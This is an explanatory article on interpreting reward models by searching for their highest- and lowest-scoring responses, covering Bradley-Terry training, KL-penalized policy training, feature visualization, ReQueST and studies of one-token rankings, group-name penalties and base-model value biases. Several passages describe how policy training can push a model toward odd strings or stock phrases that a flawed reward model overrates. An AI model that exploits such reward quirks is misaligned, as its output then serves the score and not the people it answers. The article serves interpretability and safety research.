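# Reading a reward model through its highest- and lowest-scoring texts

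## What a reward model computes and why its extremes are worth reading

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models to train the language models behind chat assistants. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training therefore pushes the assistant toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including things nobody meant to encourage.

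It is hard to find out in advance what those things are, because a reward model can have billions of parameters and comes with no written list of criteria. Researchers can test it on responses they came up with themselves, but that mostly catches the problems they already had in mind. Another approach is to search for the responses with the highest and lowest scores (extreme texts, for short) and read them. People who study image-recognition networks have long done something similar, generating the picture that most strongly activates a chosen artificial neuron. But an intensive search for extreme texts tends to end at strings no person would write, far from anything in the reward model's training data, where it isn't clear how much a score means.

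### From preference pairs to a score

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation and bits of computer code from a fixed vocabulary. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) count about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, and about 256,000 for Google's Gemma. A prompt is the text a user supplies, and a response is the text the model returns. A language model gives every token a probability of coming next, and the probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens in order. Researchers call a language model a policy when its job is to write responses and training may change how it writes them. The word comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

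The usual way to build a reward model is to take a language model and replace its final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) did this with a fine-tuned GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The training data are comparisons made by annotators, who read a prompt with two or more responses and mark which they prefer, generally under detailed instructions about what to prioritize (*The Alignment Ceiling*, 2023). A ranking can be split into pairs, so an annotator who ranks nine responses supplies 36 comparisons.

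Nobody ever tells the network that a response deserves a 7. Annotators only choose, so the scores need some statistical link to the choices. The standard link is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ and $b$ are two responses, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If $a$ scores 2 and $b$ scores 1, the gap is 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that people choose $a$ about 73% of the time. More than seventy years later, *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), a theoretical paper on preference training, still starts from the same formula.

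Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices probable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, as $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the data, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected.

| Score of chosen response minus score of rejected one | Predicted chance of the recorded choice | Loss |
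|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

Most of the training signal comes from pairs that the network orders wrongly or can barely separate. Once the better response scores five points higher, the loss is nearly zero, and widening the gap barely lowers it. So where annotators would almost always agree, the data do little to determine whether the gap should be five points or fifteen. The loss also sets no upper limit on scores, which matters to anyone searching for the highest-scoring texts.

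Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding 100 to both scores in the example makes them 102 and 101, but the gap is still 1 and the prediction is still 73%. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by some function of the prompt alone, $r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$, and state that equivalent reward functions predict exactly the same preferences. The added amount can be different for every prompt, so a reward model could add 50 to every answer about cooking and subtract 50 from every answer about tax law without changing its predictions for any comparison in its training data.

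Developers therefore set the level of the scores by convention, and conventions vary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that responses written by their annotators averaged zero. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports that the score distribution fluctuated during training and adds a loss term that pulls scores toward zero. Other developers leave the level unset. When Christian and colleagues gave ten open reward models the same prompt and scored the one-token answers that all ten vocabularies share, the average was −30.4 for one model and +16.6 for another. A score of zero would be nearly nine standard deviations above average in the first model and more than five below average in the second.

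The spread of scores also differs between reward models. Under Bradley-Terry training, a one-point difference means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that the higher-scoring response is preferred, but some reward models are trained differently. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that predict separate ratings for several qualities of a response and then combine them into one number. A point on that scale needn't correspond to any particular odds.

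So raw scores can't be compared across models or, strictly speaking, across prompts. Searches by Christian and colleagues found answers scoring 9.7 for "What is the best thing ever?" but only 7.7 for "What is the worst thing ever?" The gap could mean that the reward model penalizes gloomy answers, or it could equally be an offset between the two prompts that nothing in training would have removed.

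Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change which ones score highest and lowest. Jiang and colleagues hold that the meaning of a score is unclear outside a comparison, so they explain only comparisons. An extreme text fits that restriction because it is a response that scored higher, or lower, than every other response the search tried for the same prompt.

### Training a policy on the score

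To describe how the score changes a policy, one needs a measure of how far the policy has moved from where it began. The starting point is the base distribution, the spread of responses that the language model produced before anyone trained it on the score. The measure is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

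The KL divergence of the new policy $\pi$ from the base distribution is the average, over responses drawn from $\pi$, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under $\pi$ than under the base distribution. If nothing has changed, it is zero. If a prompt has two possible responses, each with probability 0.5, and training shifts them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. The divergence can quickly become large if the policy writes things the original model almost never wrote. For example, if it always writes one response that used to appear once in a thousand times, the divergence is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9.

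The standard training objective, in the form Rafailov and colleagues give, is to maximize the average score minus $\beta$ times this divergence, where developers choose $\beta$ to set how strongly to penalize drift. They say the penalty keeps the policy near the texts on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. According to *The Alignment Ceiling*, developers train the reward model as a classifier that tells a chosen response from a rejected one, then train the policy to maximize its raw output. Classifying pairs of fairly ordinary responses well doesn't guarantee that this output is a good thing to maximize.

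The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and $Z(x)$ makes the resulting probabilities add up to one. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies every response's factor by the same amount, which $Z(x)$ cancels. The offset that makes raw scores meaningless therefore has no effect on the trained policy.

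### Feature visualization and what carries over

The idea of understanding a network through the input that maximizes part of it comes from work on images. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to know what individual units deep inside a network respond to. A unit, or artificial neuron, produces a number for each input image, its activation. One can go through a dataset and pull out the images with the highest activations, but then somebody has to work out what those images have in common and which part of each one mattered. They made the image from scratch instead, as the solution of

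$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h(x)$$

where $h$ is the unit's activation and the condition fixes the overall magnitude of the image, so that the search can't win simply by making every pixel larger. The procedure starts from random pixels. It computes the gradient, meaning how much the activation would change if each pixel changed slightly, and moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the activation. Then it rescales the image to the average magnitude of images in the dataset and repeats until the activation stops growing.

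They ran this on networks trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural photographs, with nine random starts. Most of the starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because the mathematics doesn't guarantee a single peak. They also checked that a pattern made for one unit mostly didn't activate the others. They claimed only that a pattern that drives a unit to its maximum could be a good "first-order representation" of what the unit does.

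Larger networks gave less recognizable images. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) worked with GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on a large collection of labeled photographs. They found that plain gradient-following produces an image full of noise and fine repetitive texture, which activates the neuron strongly but doesn't resemble a real object. They connect these images to adversarial examples, inputs that exploit quirks of a network to get a strong but wrong response.

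The fix is to add a prior, a constraint that favors images with natural structure. A weak prior penalizes fine-grained noise. Another shifts and rotates the image slightly at each step, so that only patterns robust to these changes survive. A strong prior restricts the search to the output of a second network that generates realistic pictures, and the strongest option is to search real photographs instead of generating images. A stronger prior makes the result more readable, but it also makes it harder to tell what came from the network under study and what came from the prior.

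They also caution against trusting a single image. One neuron's optimized picture looked like the top of a dog's head, eyes included. When they asked for several pictures that differed from each other, some had no eyes and some had edges curving the other way, and the better guess was that the neuron responds to fur texture. Among the real photographs that activated it was one of a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur. (Later studies have asked more pointedly whether pictures of this kind help people predict a network's behavior at all.)

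Much of this applies to reward models. The response replaces the image, and the score replaces the activation. The network is differentiable, so gradients are available. A language model can act as the prior by restricting the search to text to which it assigns high probability. Christian and colleagues draw this comparison and call the results of their searches linguistic "superstimuli". The choice of prior involves the same trade-off. An unconstrained search over tokens can return gibberish, while picking the highest-scoring response from an ordinary batch returns readable text shaped largely by the model that wrote it.

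Reward models differ from neurons in several ways, some of which make them harder to interpret. A neuron may, with luck, correspond to something like fur, but a reward model's score is the output of the entire network and combines accuracy, tone, length, politeness and whatever else swayed the annotators. A top-scoring response may therefore have several unrelated attractions, and reading it won't show which of them raised the score. This is the same problem as in the dog's head example, but worse. The lowest-scoring responses are probably easier to interpret than the low end of a neuron, because every training pair includes a response that the annotators rejected.

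Text is also discrete. A pixel can get slightly brighter, but a token can't move slightly closer to "love", so a gradient can only help choose which swaps to try, which must then be checked. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. With Llama 3's vocabulary, there are 128,000 one-token responses, about 16 billion two-token responses and about two quadrillion three-token responses. It is feasible to score every one-token response, which has no counterpart for images, but not every response of a useful length.

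The extremes also depend on the prompt. A neuron in an image classifier has one set of inputs that activate it most, whereas a reward model has different highest- and lowest-scoring texts for each prompt. When Christian and colleagues changed "best thing ever" to "worst thing ever" in the prompt, words with negative sentiment moved up, as expected, but the new ranking was not the reverse of the old one. Many tokens scored badly as answers to both questions, and a few scored well on both. An extreme text is evidence about one prompt, so a general claim about the reward model needs extreme texts from many prompts.

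Reading the extremes is more urgent for reward models than for neurons because policy training maximizes the reward model's score, limited mainly by the KL penalty. Nobody deploys a system trained to maximize a dog-fur neuron's activation, so that neuron's strangest input is just a curiosity. A strange text with a very high reward score might be an accident of the search, or it might be an early example of what training will produce.

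### An early version with simulated agents

Before the current work on text, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, used extremes both to inspect a reward model and to repair it. They name feature visualization among their inspirations. They worked with agents that move through simple simulated environments. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a generative model of the environment, which can produce plausible sequences of states and actions without the agent having to act in the environment itself. It then repeatedly synthesizes behavior, has a user label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and retrains the reward model on the labels.

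Some of the synthetic behavior is generated to have the highest reward the current model predicts. If the user finds it mediocre, the reward model has a false positive, and the user's label corrects it. The method also generates behavior with the lowest predicted reward, to check that what the model scores as dangerous really is, and to supply examples of danger that ordinary data lack. Other queries show behavior on which several copies of the reward model disagree, or behavior unlike anything labeled so far. Each query maximizes its target plus $\lambda$ times the log-probability of the behavior under the generative model. This added term is a prior in the sense used for images, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

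Their clearest example is a navigation task on a square, with a goal region toward the lower left and a trap toward the upper right. The initial demonstrations start in the lower left corner and move up and to the right through a neutral area to reach the goal. The reward model extrapolated that going further in that direction was even better, so the first reward-maximizing queries were in the far corner, well past the goal. The error is obvious from those queries, and labeling them as neutral corrected it. After a few more rounds, the highest-reward queries clustered in the goal and the lowest-reward ones in the trap. The finished reward model recognized every unsafe state, and the agent trained on it never entered the trap. Baseline methods that collected data by acting in the training environment did not learn to recognize any unsafe states, and they produced agents that failed 75% of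 the time.

The test conditions somewhat favored the method. The users were simulated and labeled everything correctly, and the experimenters put the trap where an agent in training would rarely go. When Reddy and colleagues tested in the training environment instead, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. The value of each kind of query also varied. Dropping only the reward-maximizing queries didn't hurt performance in the navigation task. In a car-racing game, dropping the reward-minimizing queries hurt performance the most, because the car seldom leaves the road unless the method searches for cases where it does. This is decent evidence that the low end of the scale deserves attention in its own right.

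Navigation worked with $\lambda$ at zero. In car racing, the optimized sequences were incomprehensible even at high $\lambda$, so each one had to start from a real frame of the game, with the learned dynamics determining the rest. Text is likely to be closer to car racing. Text is also harder because the score of a Bradley-Terry reward model has no upper bound, whereas ReQueST's reward was an average of three fixed values, one for each label, so no behavior could score above the value for "good".

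### Two questions about what the reward model learned

Someone who asks what a reward model learned may want to know which scores it assigns to which responses, including responses nobody will ever write. Or they may want to know what training on those scores would push a policy to write.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) observes that earlier interpretability work in reinforcement learning had studied policies, and argues for examining the learned reward directly because it may contain failures that a simplified stand-in would miss. Reward functions can look different and still be equivalent, so Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, convert a reward function into a simpler equivalent before trying to read it. With Bradley-Terry scores, readers can ignore any constant added to all the scores for the same prompt.

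The solution for the ideal policy shows how much the two questions can differ. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the base distribution makes a garbled string $10^{100}$ times rarer than an ordinary reply, as can happen with twenty tokens that are each a hundred thousand times less likely than a normal choice. The string would have to score 23 points higher than the ordinary reply for the trained policy to write both equally often. Two reward models could therefore give such strings very different scores and still produce policies that nobody could tell apart.

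If a stock phrase appears in one response out of twenty and adds 0.3 to the score with everything else equal, the exponential factor is $e^3$, about 20, and the phrase ends up in roughly half of all responses. A search for the most extreme text could easily miss a bonus that small.

Christian and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Many of their top-scoring sequences aren't grammatical, and they expect this to distinguish the reward model from the language model that developers eventually train on it. They also list as a limitation that nobody knows how a reward model's quirks interact with the pretrained model and the KL penalty. The interaction depends heavily on $\beta$. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the exponential factor outweighs the original probabilities, and the ideal policy for each prompt approaches the single highest-scoring response that the base model could produce at all, however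 odd it is.

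## Scoring every possible one-token answer

When a response can be only one token long, a reward model can score every possible response. The highest and lowest scores are then the true extremes, which a search over longer texts cannot guarantee finding. Christian and colleagues scored every one-token response with ten open reward models. Nine came from the top twenty on the leaderboard of RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. Four of the ten were based on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3 or its minor updates. The largest had 27 billion parameters.

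Christian and colleagues gave each reward model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as the entire response. They then sorted the tokens by score, calling those at the top optimal and those at the bottom pessimal. The approach was partly inspired by the programmer Bruce Dawson, who argued that since there are only four billion floating-point numbers, one may as well test a math function on all of them.

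Many of the candidates aren't sensible answers to any question, because a vocabulary also includes code, emoji, runs of blank space and control tokens. Scoring them all is slow because a reward model returns only one number per pass, whereas a language model returns the probabilities of all possible next tokens in a single pass. Ranking the whole vocabulary for one prompt takes about 128,000 passes with Llama 3's tokens and twice that with Gemma's.

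Christian and colleagues also tried reading next-token probabilities from Gemma language models, which takes less compute. Words such as "The" and "A" ranked near the top, presumably because so many replies begin with them. The versions without chat training also ranked "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" highly, but none of those three came near the top in the reward models.

### Love, freedom and what came last

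Two of the ten reward models come from the same developer, and their lists differ a good deal.

| | Built on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | Built on Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 4.56 ("LOVE") | 3.36 ("freedom") |
| Also near the top | felicity, sonder, wonder, hope, bliss, joy | love, life, connection, imagination, opportunity, discovery |
| Lowest score | −9.63 (words for sexual violence and a racial slur) | −11.43 (".assertFalse") |
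| Also near the bottom | words for murder and massacre, "Hitler", more slurs, profanity, "ransomware", "pathologist" | other fragments of code, rows of asterisks and number signs, "jihadists", "homosexuals" |

Both top lists read like answers a person might give. The Gemma-based model's top answers are mostly feelings, while the Llama-based model's include more things a person might pursue. (The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as complex as one's own.) Grammar hardly affects the scores. The Gemma-based model scored "miraculous" slightly above "miracle", though only the noun is a grammatical answer to the question.

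In the Llama-based model, "freedom" beat "love" by only 0.11 points, which under the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that about 53% of people would prefer "freedom". The two bottom lists differ much more, since one consists of terrible things and offensive words and the other is mostly code fragments.

The other eight reward models also have a fairly stable top and an erratic bottom. Some spelling of "love" came first in eight of the ten models, and the exceptions were "freedom" and "LIFE". Violent crime recurs in most of the bottom lists, but "Syria", "Venezuela" and "Crimea" appear in one, both "Democrats" and "Republicans" in another, and "airlines", "semesters" and "glanced" in a third. The top lists contain oddities too. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the control token that marks the end of a text ranked just below "LOVE", and "InterruptedException", a programming term, made the top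 twenty.

### Why the top is more spread out than the bottom

In all ten reward models, most tokens score fairly low and a small number score far above the rest. Skewness measures this asymmetry and is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when the long tail is on the high side. It ranged from 0.07, which is practically symmetric, to 1.76. In the Gemma-based model from the table, the best token is about 7.0 standard deviations above the average and the worst is about 3.1 below it. The figures for the Llama-based model are 6.3 and 2.9.

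Some of this skew probably comes from the question. There are only a few dozen good one-word answers to "what is the greatest thing ever" and tens of thousands that are about equally useless, so a sensible reward model would also produce a long upper tail. The results for "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?" fit this explanation, because they also had a long upper tail, but with words of negative sentiment scoring well. Christian and colleagues add that such a skew may be useful, since training pushes a policy toward the top of the scale, where fine distinctions matter most.

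They also looked for an asymmetry that the number of good answers wouldn't explain so easily. They used two published lists of words marked as positive or negative, one of which rates each word from −5 to 5. As expected, more positive words scored higher as answers to the "greatest" prompt. But in eight of the ten models, the slope was steeper among the positive words than among the negative ones, meaning that the score changed more between mildly and intensely good words than between mildly and intensely bad ones. With "best" in place of "greatest", this was true of nine of the ten models. With "worst", the slope was steeper among the negative words on average, but in only five of the ten models individually.

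Christian and colleagues compare this to a finding about people. Given a choice between an exciting vacation with big advantages and big drawbacks and a bland one with neither, people tend to pick the exciting one both when asked which they prefer and when asked which to cancel. The wording of the question directs their attention to the good features or to the bad ones. Annotators nearly always ask themselves which response is better, so Christian and colleagues suspect that reward models end up with a finer scale for good qualities than for bad ones, which would be unfortunate for training meant to prevent harmful output.

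This is a guess, and they didn't test it by training a reward model on judgments of which response is worse. Choosing the better of two responses also identifies the worse one, so asking annotators to pick the worse response would produce the same data unless the wording changed what they noticed. The loss function may also contribute, because once a response is clearly the worse of the pair, making it even worse barely changes the loss.

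### Tokens that score the same whatever the question

Comparing the "best" and "worst" prompts helps interpret the lists, because a token can score highly without being a good answer to the particular question. When Christian and colleagues added each token's two scores, the highest-scoring tokens included many evasions, such as "subjective", "depends", "disputed" and "impossible", which are acceptable replies to either question. The lowest-scoring tokens included code, profanity and names for groups of people.

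Subtracting one score from the other removes the part of a token's score that doesn't depend on the question. The resulting lists are the most readable in the study. For most models, "joy", "happiness" and "love" are at one end, and "war", "murder", "cancer" and "genocide" are at the other. One model scores "pizza" above "happiness", with "bacon" and "tacos" close behind. No stray code appears in the first or last twenty tokens for any of the ten models. This suggests that the code in the original bottom list scored badly mainly because it isn't an answer, rather than because the reward model rates it as something bad in the world.

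A word might also score higher because it is common. Christian and colleagues tested this with word frequencies from a large collection of written and spoken British English. More frequent words scored significantly higher in all ten models for the "best" prompt, in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". Because pleasant words tend to be common, they repeated the analysis while holding sentiment constant, and the effect was then significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

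They call this a "mere-exposure effect", after people's tendency to like what they have encountered often, and suspect that it comes from the underlying language model, which was originally trained to give common words high probability. The evidence is decent for the "worst" prompt but thin for "best", where eight models no longer show a significant effect. It's also odd that "best" and "greatest" differ on this, since the two prompts produce very similar scores. And "sonder", which hardly anyone uses, is near the very top of one model's list.

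### Comparison with people's rankings

To test whether the rankings resemble what people value, Christian and colleagues used data from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two things taken from Wikipedia and asks "Which do you rank higher?" The site converts the choices into ratings with the Elo system from chess. The data covered 7,530 items, 12,515 users and about 1.8 million comparisons. Many of the items are phrases, such as "Freedom of the press", so responses were no longer limited to one token. They changed the prompt to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

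To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of items and counts how many pairs the two rankings put in the same order ($C$) and how many in opposite orders ($D$). If there are no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for a ranking and its reverse, and near 0 for unrelated rankings. A tau of 0.5 means the two rankings order 75% of pairs the same way and 25% the opposite way.

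| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Share of pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two reward models (average) | 0.55 | 77.5% |
| A reward model and people (average) | 0.29 | 64.5% |
| Reward models and people, on people's top 100 items | 0.19 | 59.5% |
| Reward models and people, on people's bottom 100 items | 0.08 | 54% |

The reward models agree with each other considerably more than with the site's users, but not enough to be interchangeable. Five of the ten ranked "Unconditional love" first, while one ranked "Sports bra" first and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first.

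The last two rows shouldn't be compared with the 0.29, because correlations tend to shrink when they cover only items that people rated about equally. The two rows can be compared with each other, and the reward models do somewhat better at the top. At the bottom, they barely do better than chance. A random ordering of a hundred items typically gives a correlation within about 0.07 of zero. People ranked "The Holocaust" last of all, and most of the reward models placed it substantially higher.

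Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the reward models are wrong. The site's users chose to take part and don't represent any population, they saw pictures, and the question "Which do you rank higher?" doesn't specify a criterion. People ranked "Universe" first and "Gravity" seventh, which looks more like a judgment of importance than of goodness. The reward models placed both about 320th on average and ranked emotions and ideals highest. Christian and colleagues suggest a system that learns only from text may undervalue things like "Breathing", which people ranked about 17th and the reward models 321st. The two lists may also measure slightly different things.

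### Names for groups of people

Some of the largest disagreements involve sex and identity. People ranked "Human sexual activity" 45th out of 7,530, while the reward models ranked it 5,913th on average. For "Black people", the ranks were about 203rd and 6,591st. The one-token lists show a similar pattern. In the Llama-based model from the table, "homosexuals" was the second-lowest token, below nearly all the code. In the Gemma-based model, a plural noun for Black people was among the lowest.

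Christian and colleagues propose that this is a side effect of training reward models to penalize harmful content. If words for minority groups appear mostly in hateful or otherwise unsafe responses, which annotators reject, a reward model can learn to give the words themselves lower scores. Hate-speech detectors have had a similar problem, flagging harmless sentences containing words like "Muslim" or "mosque" because those words rarely appeared in neutral contexts in their training data. Christian and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively, since the models' developers documented their training data too poorly for anyone to trace a particular score to a particular cause.

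The results for the "worst" prompt support their explanation. A reward model that had learned to treat a group as bad should give that group's name a high score as an answer to "what is the worst thing ever", but these tokens scored low as answers to both questions. In the Gemma-based model, the tokens with the lowest combined scores include names for Arabs, Africans, Asians and Hispanics, but also "Whites" and "Germans". This looks more like a penalty for mentioning any group than a bias against particular ones. The low scores, which Christian and colleagues call "linguistic erasure", could still do harm, because a policy trained on them might learn to avoid talking about these groups, even when a user has a good reason to ask.

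More recent evidence comes from responses of ordinary length. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test on Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a newer open reward model. The test used pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. It sampled 16 responses per prompt and kept those that fit both prompts unchanged. The reward model then scored each of these responses under both prompts, and it gave systematically higher scores under the white and male versions.

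A constant bonus for every response to the "male" version of a prompt would cancel out in policy training, so it is less harmful than it sounds. The paper traces the practical harm to a second bonus, which the reward model gave to content tailored to the prompt. This bonus pushes a policy to write different answers for different groups.

### The language model underneath

Reward models trained for the same purpose rank words very differently. To find out why, Christian and colleagues measured how similar each pair of models' rankings were for the "greatest" prompt. They tested four possible predictors of similarity, which were whether the two models had the same base model (the language model from which training started), whether they had the same developer, how close they were in size, and how close they were on the RewardBench leaderboard. Each factor predicted similarity when tested alone.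 When the factors were combined, closeness on the leaderboard accounted for almost all of the effect. The best-fitting regression kept only leaderboard closeness (coefficient 0.69) and base model (0.05), and explained 80% of the variance in similarity.

The factors are hard to separate in these ten models, though. The three 27-billion-parameter Gemma models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th on the leaderboard. Three 8-billion-parameter models built on Llama 3.1 ranked 10th, 11th and 12th, and the three built on Llama 3 or 3.2 ranked 17th, 19th and 20th. Models that ranked close together mostly had the same base and a similar size, so the small coefficient for the base model doesn't show that the base matters little.

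A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested the base model's role more directly. It used word lists that psychologists had already validated instead of an informal reading of top-twenty lists. One of them, the "Big Two" dictionary, covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "freedom", "ability"), and communion, relationships with others ("love", "family", "friendship"). Another covers five moral concerns: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The study scored these words with the same ten reward models under 54 prompts, half asking for something like the best thing in the world and half for the worst.

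Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words, such as "freedom", higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words, such as "love", higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, as expected if the models score how good these words are and not just how familiar. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Among each model's ten top-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words, averaging 3.67 and 2.33.

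The results for the moral word lists were less clear. Under the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher, and Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. Only the difference for care reversed under the negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so for each of those lists, one family may score the words higher whatever the prompt is.

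### Treating two language models as a reward model

If the base model is the source, the same difference should appear in Llama and Gemma before they are trained as reward models. It appeared in both the chat-trained and the plain pretrained versions, with Llama ranking agency words higher by probability and Gemma ranking communion words higher.

Christian and colleagues then found a way to run the token search on the language models themselves. Solved for the score, the formula for the ideal policy gives

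$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

For any two language models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the implied reward is the one that would have turned the first into the second. It is highest for the tokens whose probability under the second model is largest relative to their probability under the first.

Used directly, this formula mostly turns up junk. Suppose one model gives a meaningless token a probability of $10^{-12}$ and the other gives it $10^{-8}$. The ratio is ten thousand, and its logarithm is 9.2, but neither model will ever write the token. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With $p$ and $q$ for the token's probability under the first and second model, this weighted log-ratio is

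$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\log q - \log p)$$

The junk token now gets about 0.00000005. A token whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 gets 0.44, even though its ratio is only three.

To check the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma until it answered such prompts with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" or "hierarchy", and compared it with the original. On held-out prompts in the same chat format, the measure ranked those ten words highest. Three of the seven alternative measures did equally well on that test. They preferred this one partly for convenience, because swapping the two models only flips the sign of every result.

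For small chat versions of Gemma and Llama given the "greatest" prompt, the measure ranked "Freedom" highest, as the token Llama favored most. A formatting symbol for bold text ranked lowest, with "Love" just above it. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

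The lists are less tidy further down. In the first comparison, Llama's side also includes "Friend" and the fragment "Har", which look like the beginnings of "friendship" and "harmony", both communion words. A language model's next-token probabilities cover only the first token of an answer, so "Love", a single token, has an advantage over words made of several tokens.

### Controlled training runs

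The ten public reward models differ in many ways besides their base, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same data, settings and loss for both. One pair of runs used about 77,000 comparisons from the public Skywork dataset. Others used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and scored the whole vocabulary with each copy.

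The gap between how the Llama-based and Gemma-based models ranked agency and communion words was widest at the start of the Skywork runs. It narrowed over the first few saved copies, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. During training, the Gemma-based model raised words like "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based one raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy". Changing the source of the data made little difference, but more data helped. By one estimate, mitigating the gap takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

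A reward model built on a third base model, from Alibaba's open Qwen family, favored communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with Llama persisted even with the largest amount of data.

These runs are the best evidence in either paper because only the base model and, slightly, its size varied. They don't show how the preference survives. The layer that produced word probabilities is gone, so the preference must be inherited through the network's internal representations, but Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

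The follow-up also changes how the original pair of lists might be interpreted. According to Christian and colleagues, the developer of the "love" and "freedom" models trained both on the same preference data. The earlier paper suggested that violent words at the bottom of one list might reflect a stronger harmlessness objective, and code at the bottom of the other a stronger helpfulness objective, but this explanation is hard to reconcile with identical data. The two models still differ clearly on agency and communion after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which might make inherited preferences unusually persistent. This pair may therefore show stronger inheritance than a typical pair of reward models.

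The lowest-scoring tokens look even less consistent in the new runs. The Gemma-based model trained on Skywork data had "sonder" near the top, as its public counterpart did. But the public model had words about violence and slurs at the bottom, while the new one had Tibetan marks and unassigned character codes.

### One-word answers as evidence

The obvious objection is that a reward model scores paragraphs in training and may never have been given a one-word answer. Other work shows that reward models can give unreliable scores to text whose form differs from their training data. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained on full responses with the Bradley-Terry loss may give arbitrary scores to unfinished ones. *TreeBoN* (2024) reports that one 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores for the first few words of a response didn't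 align well with its scores for the whole response.

These results apply only by analogy, because "love" is a complete answer to a question that asks for one word. The top lists also make sense and change sensibly when "greatest" becomes "worst", which is evidence against the scores being arbitrary. But ".assertFalse" isn't a complete answer to any question, and the objection is much stronger at the bottom of the lists, where the tokens are often fragments and the models disagree most.

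Christian and colleagues accept much of this. They write that single-token responses place "strong bounds on interpretability" and that the relevance of their findings to real use is uncertain, because they studied reward models apart from the policies those models train. In the follow-up, they answer that the results held across 54 wordings of the prompt and that gradient-based searches for longer responses show the same qualitative patterns, which they describe as preliminary evidence. But all 54 wordings ask for the best or worst thing in the world, so they test sensitivity to phrasing more than to subject.

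They also concede that using short responses limits which prompts anyone can study this way. A single token can't be long-winded, well organized, flattering or wrong about a detail, so even a complete ranking of the vocabulary can't show how a reward model scores those qualities.

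## Keeping the best or the worst of many sampled responses

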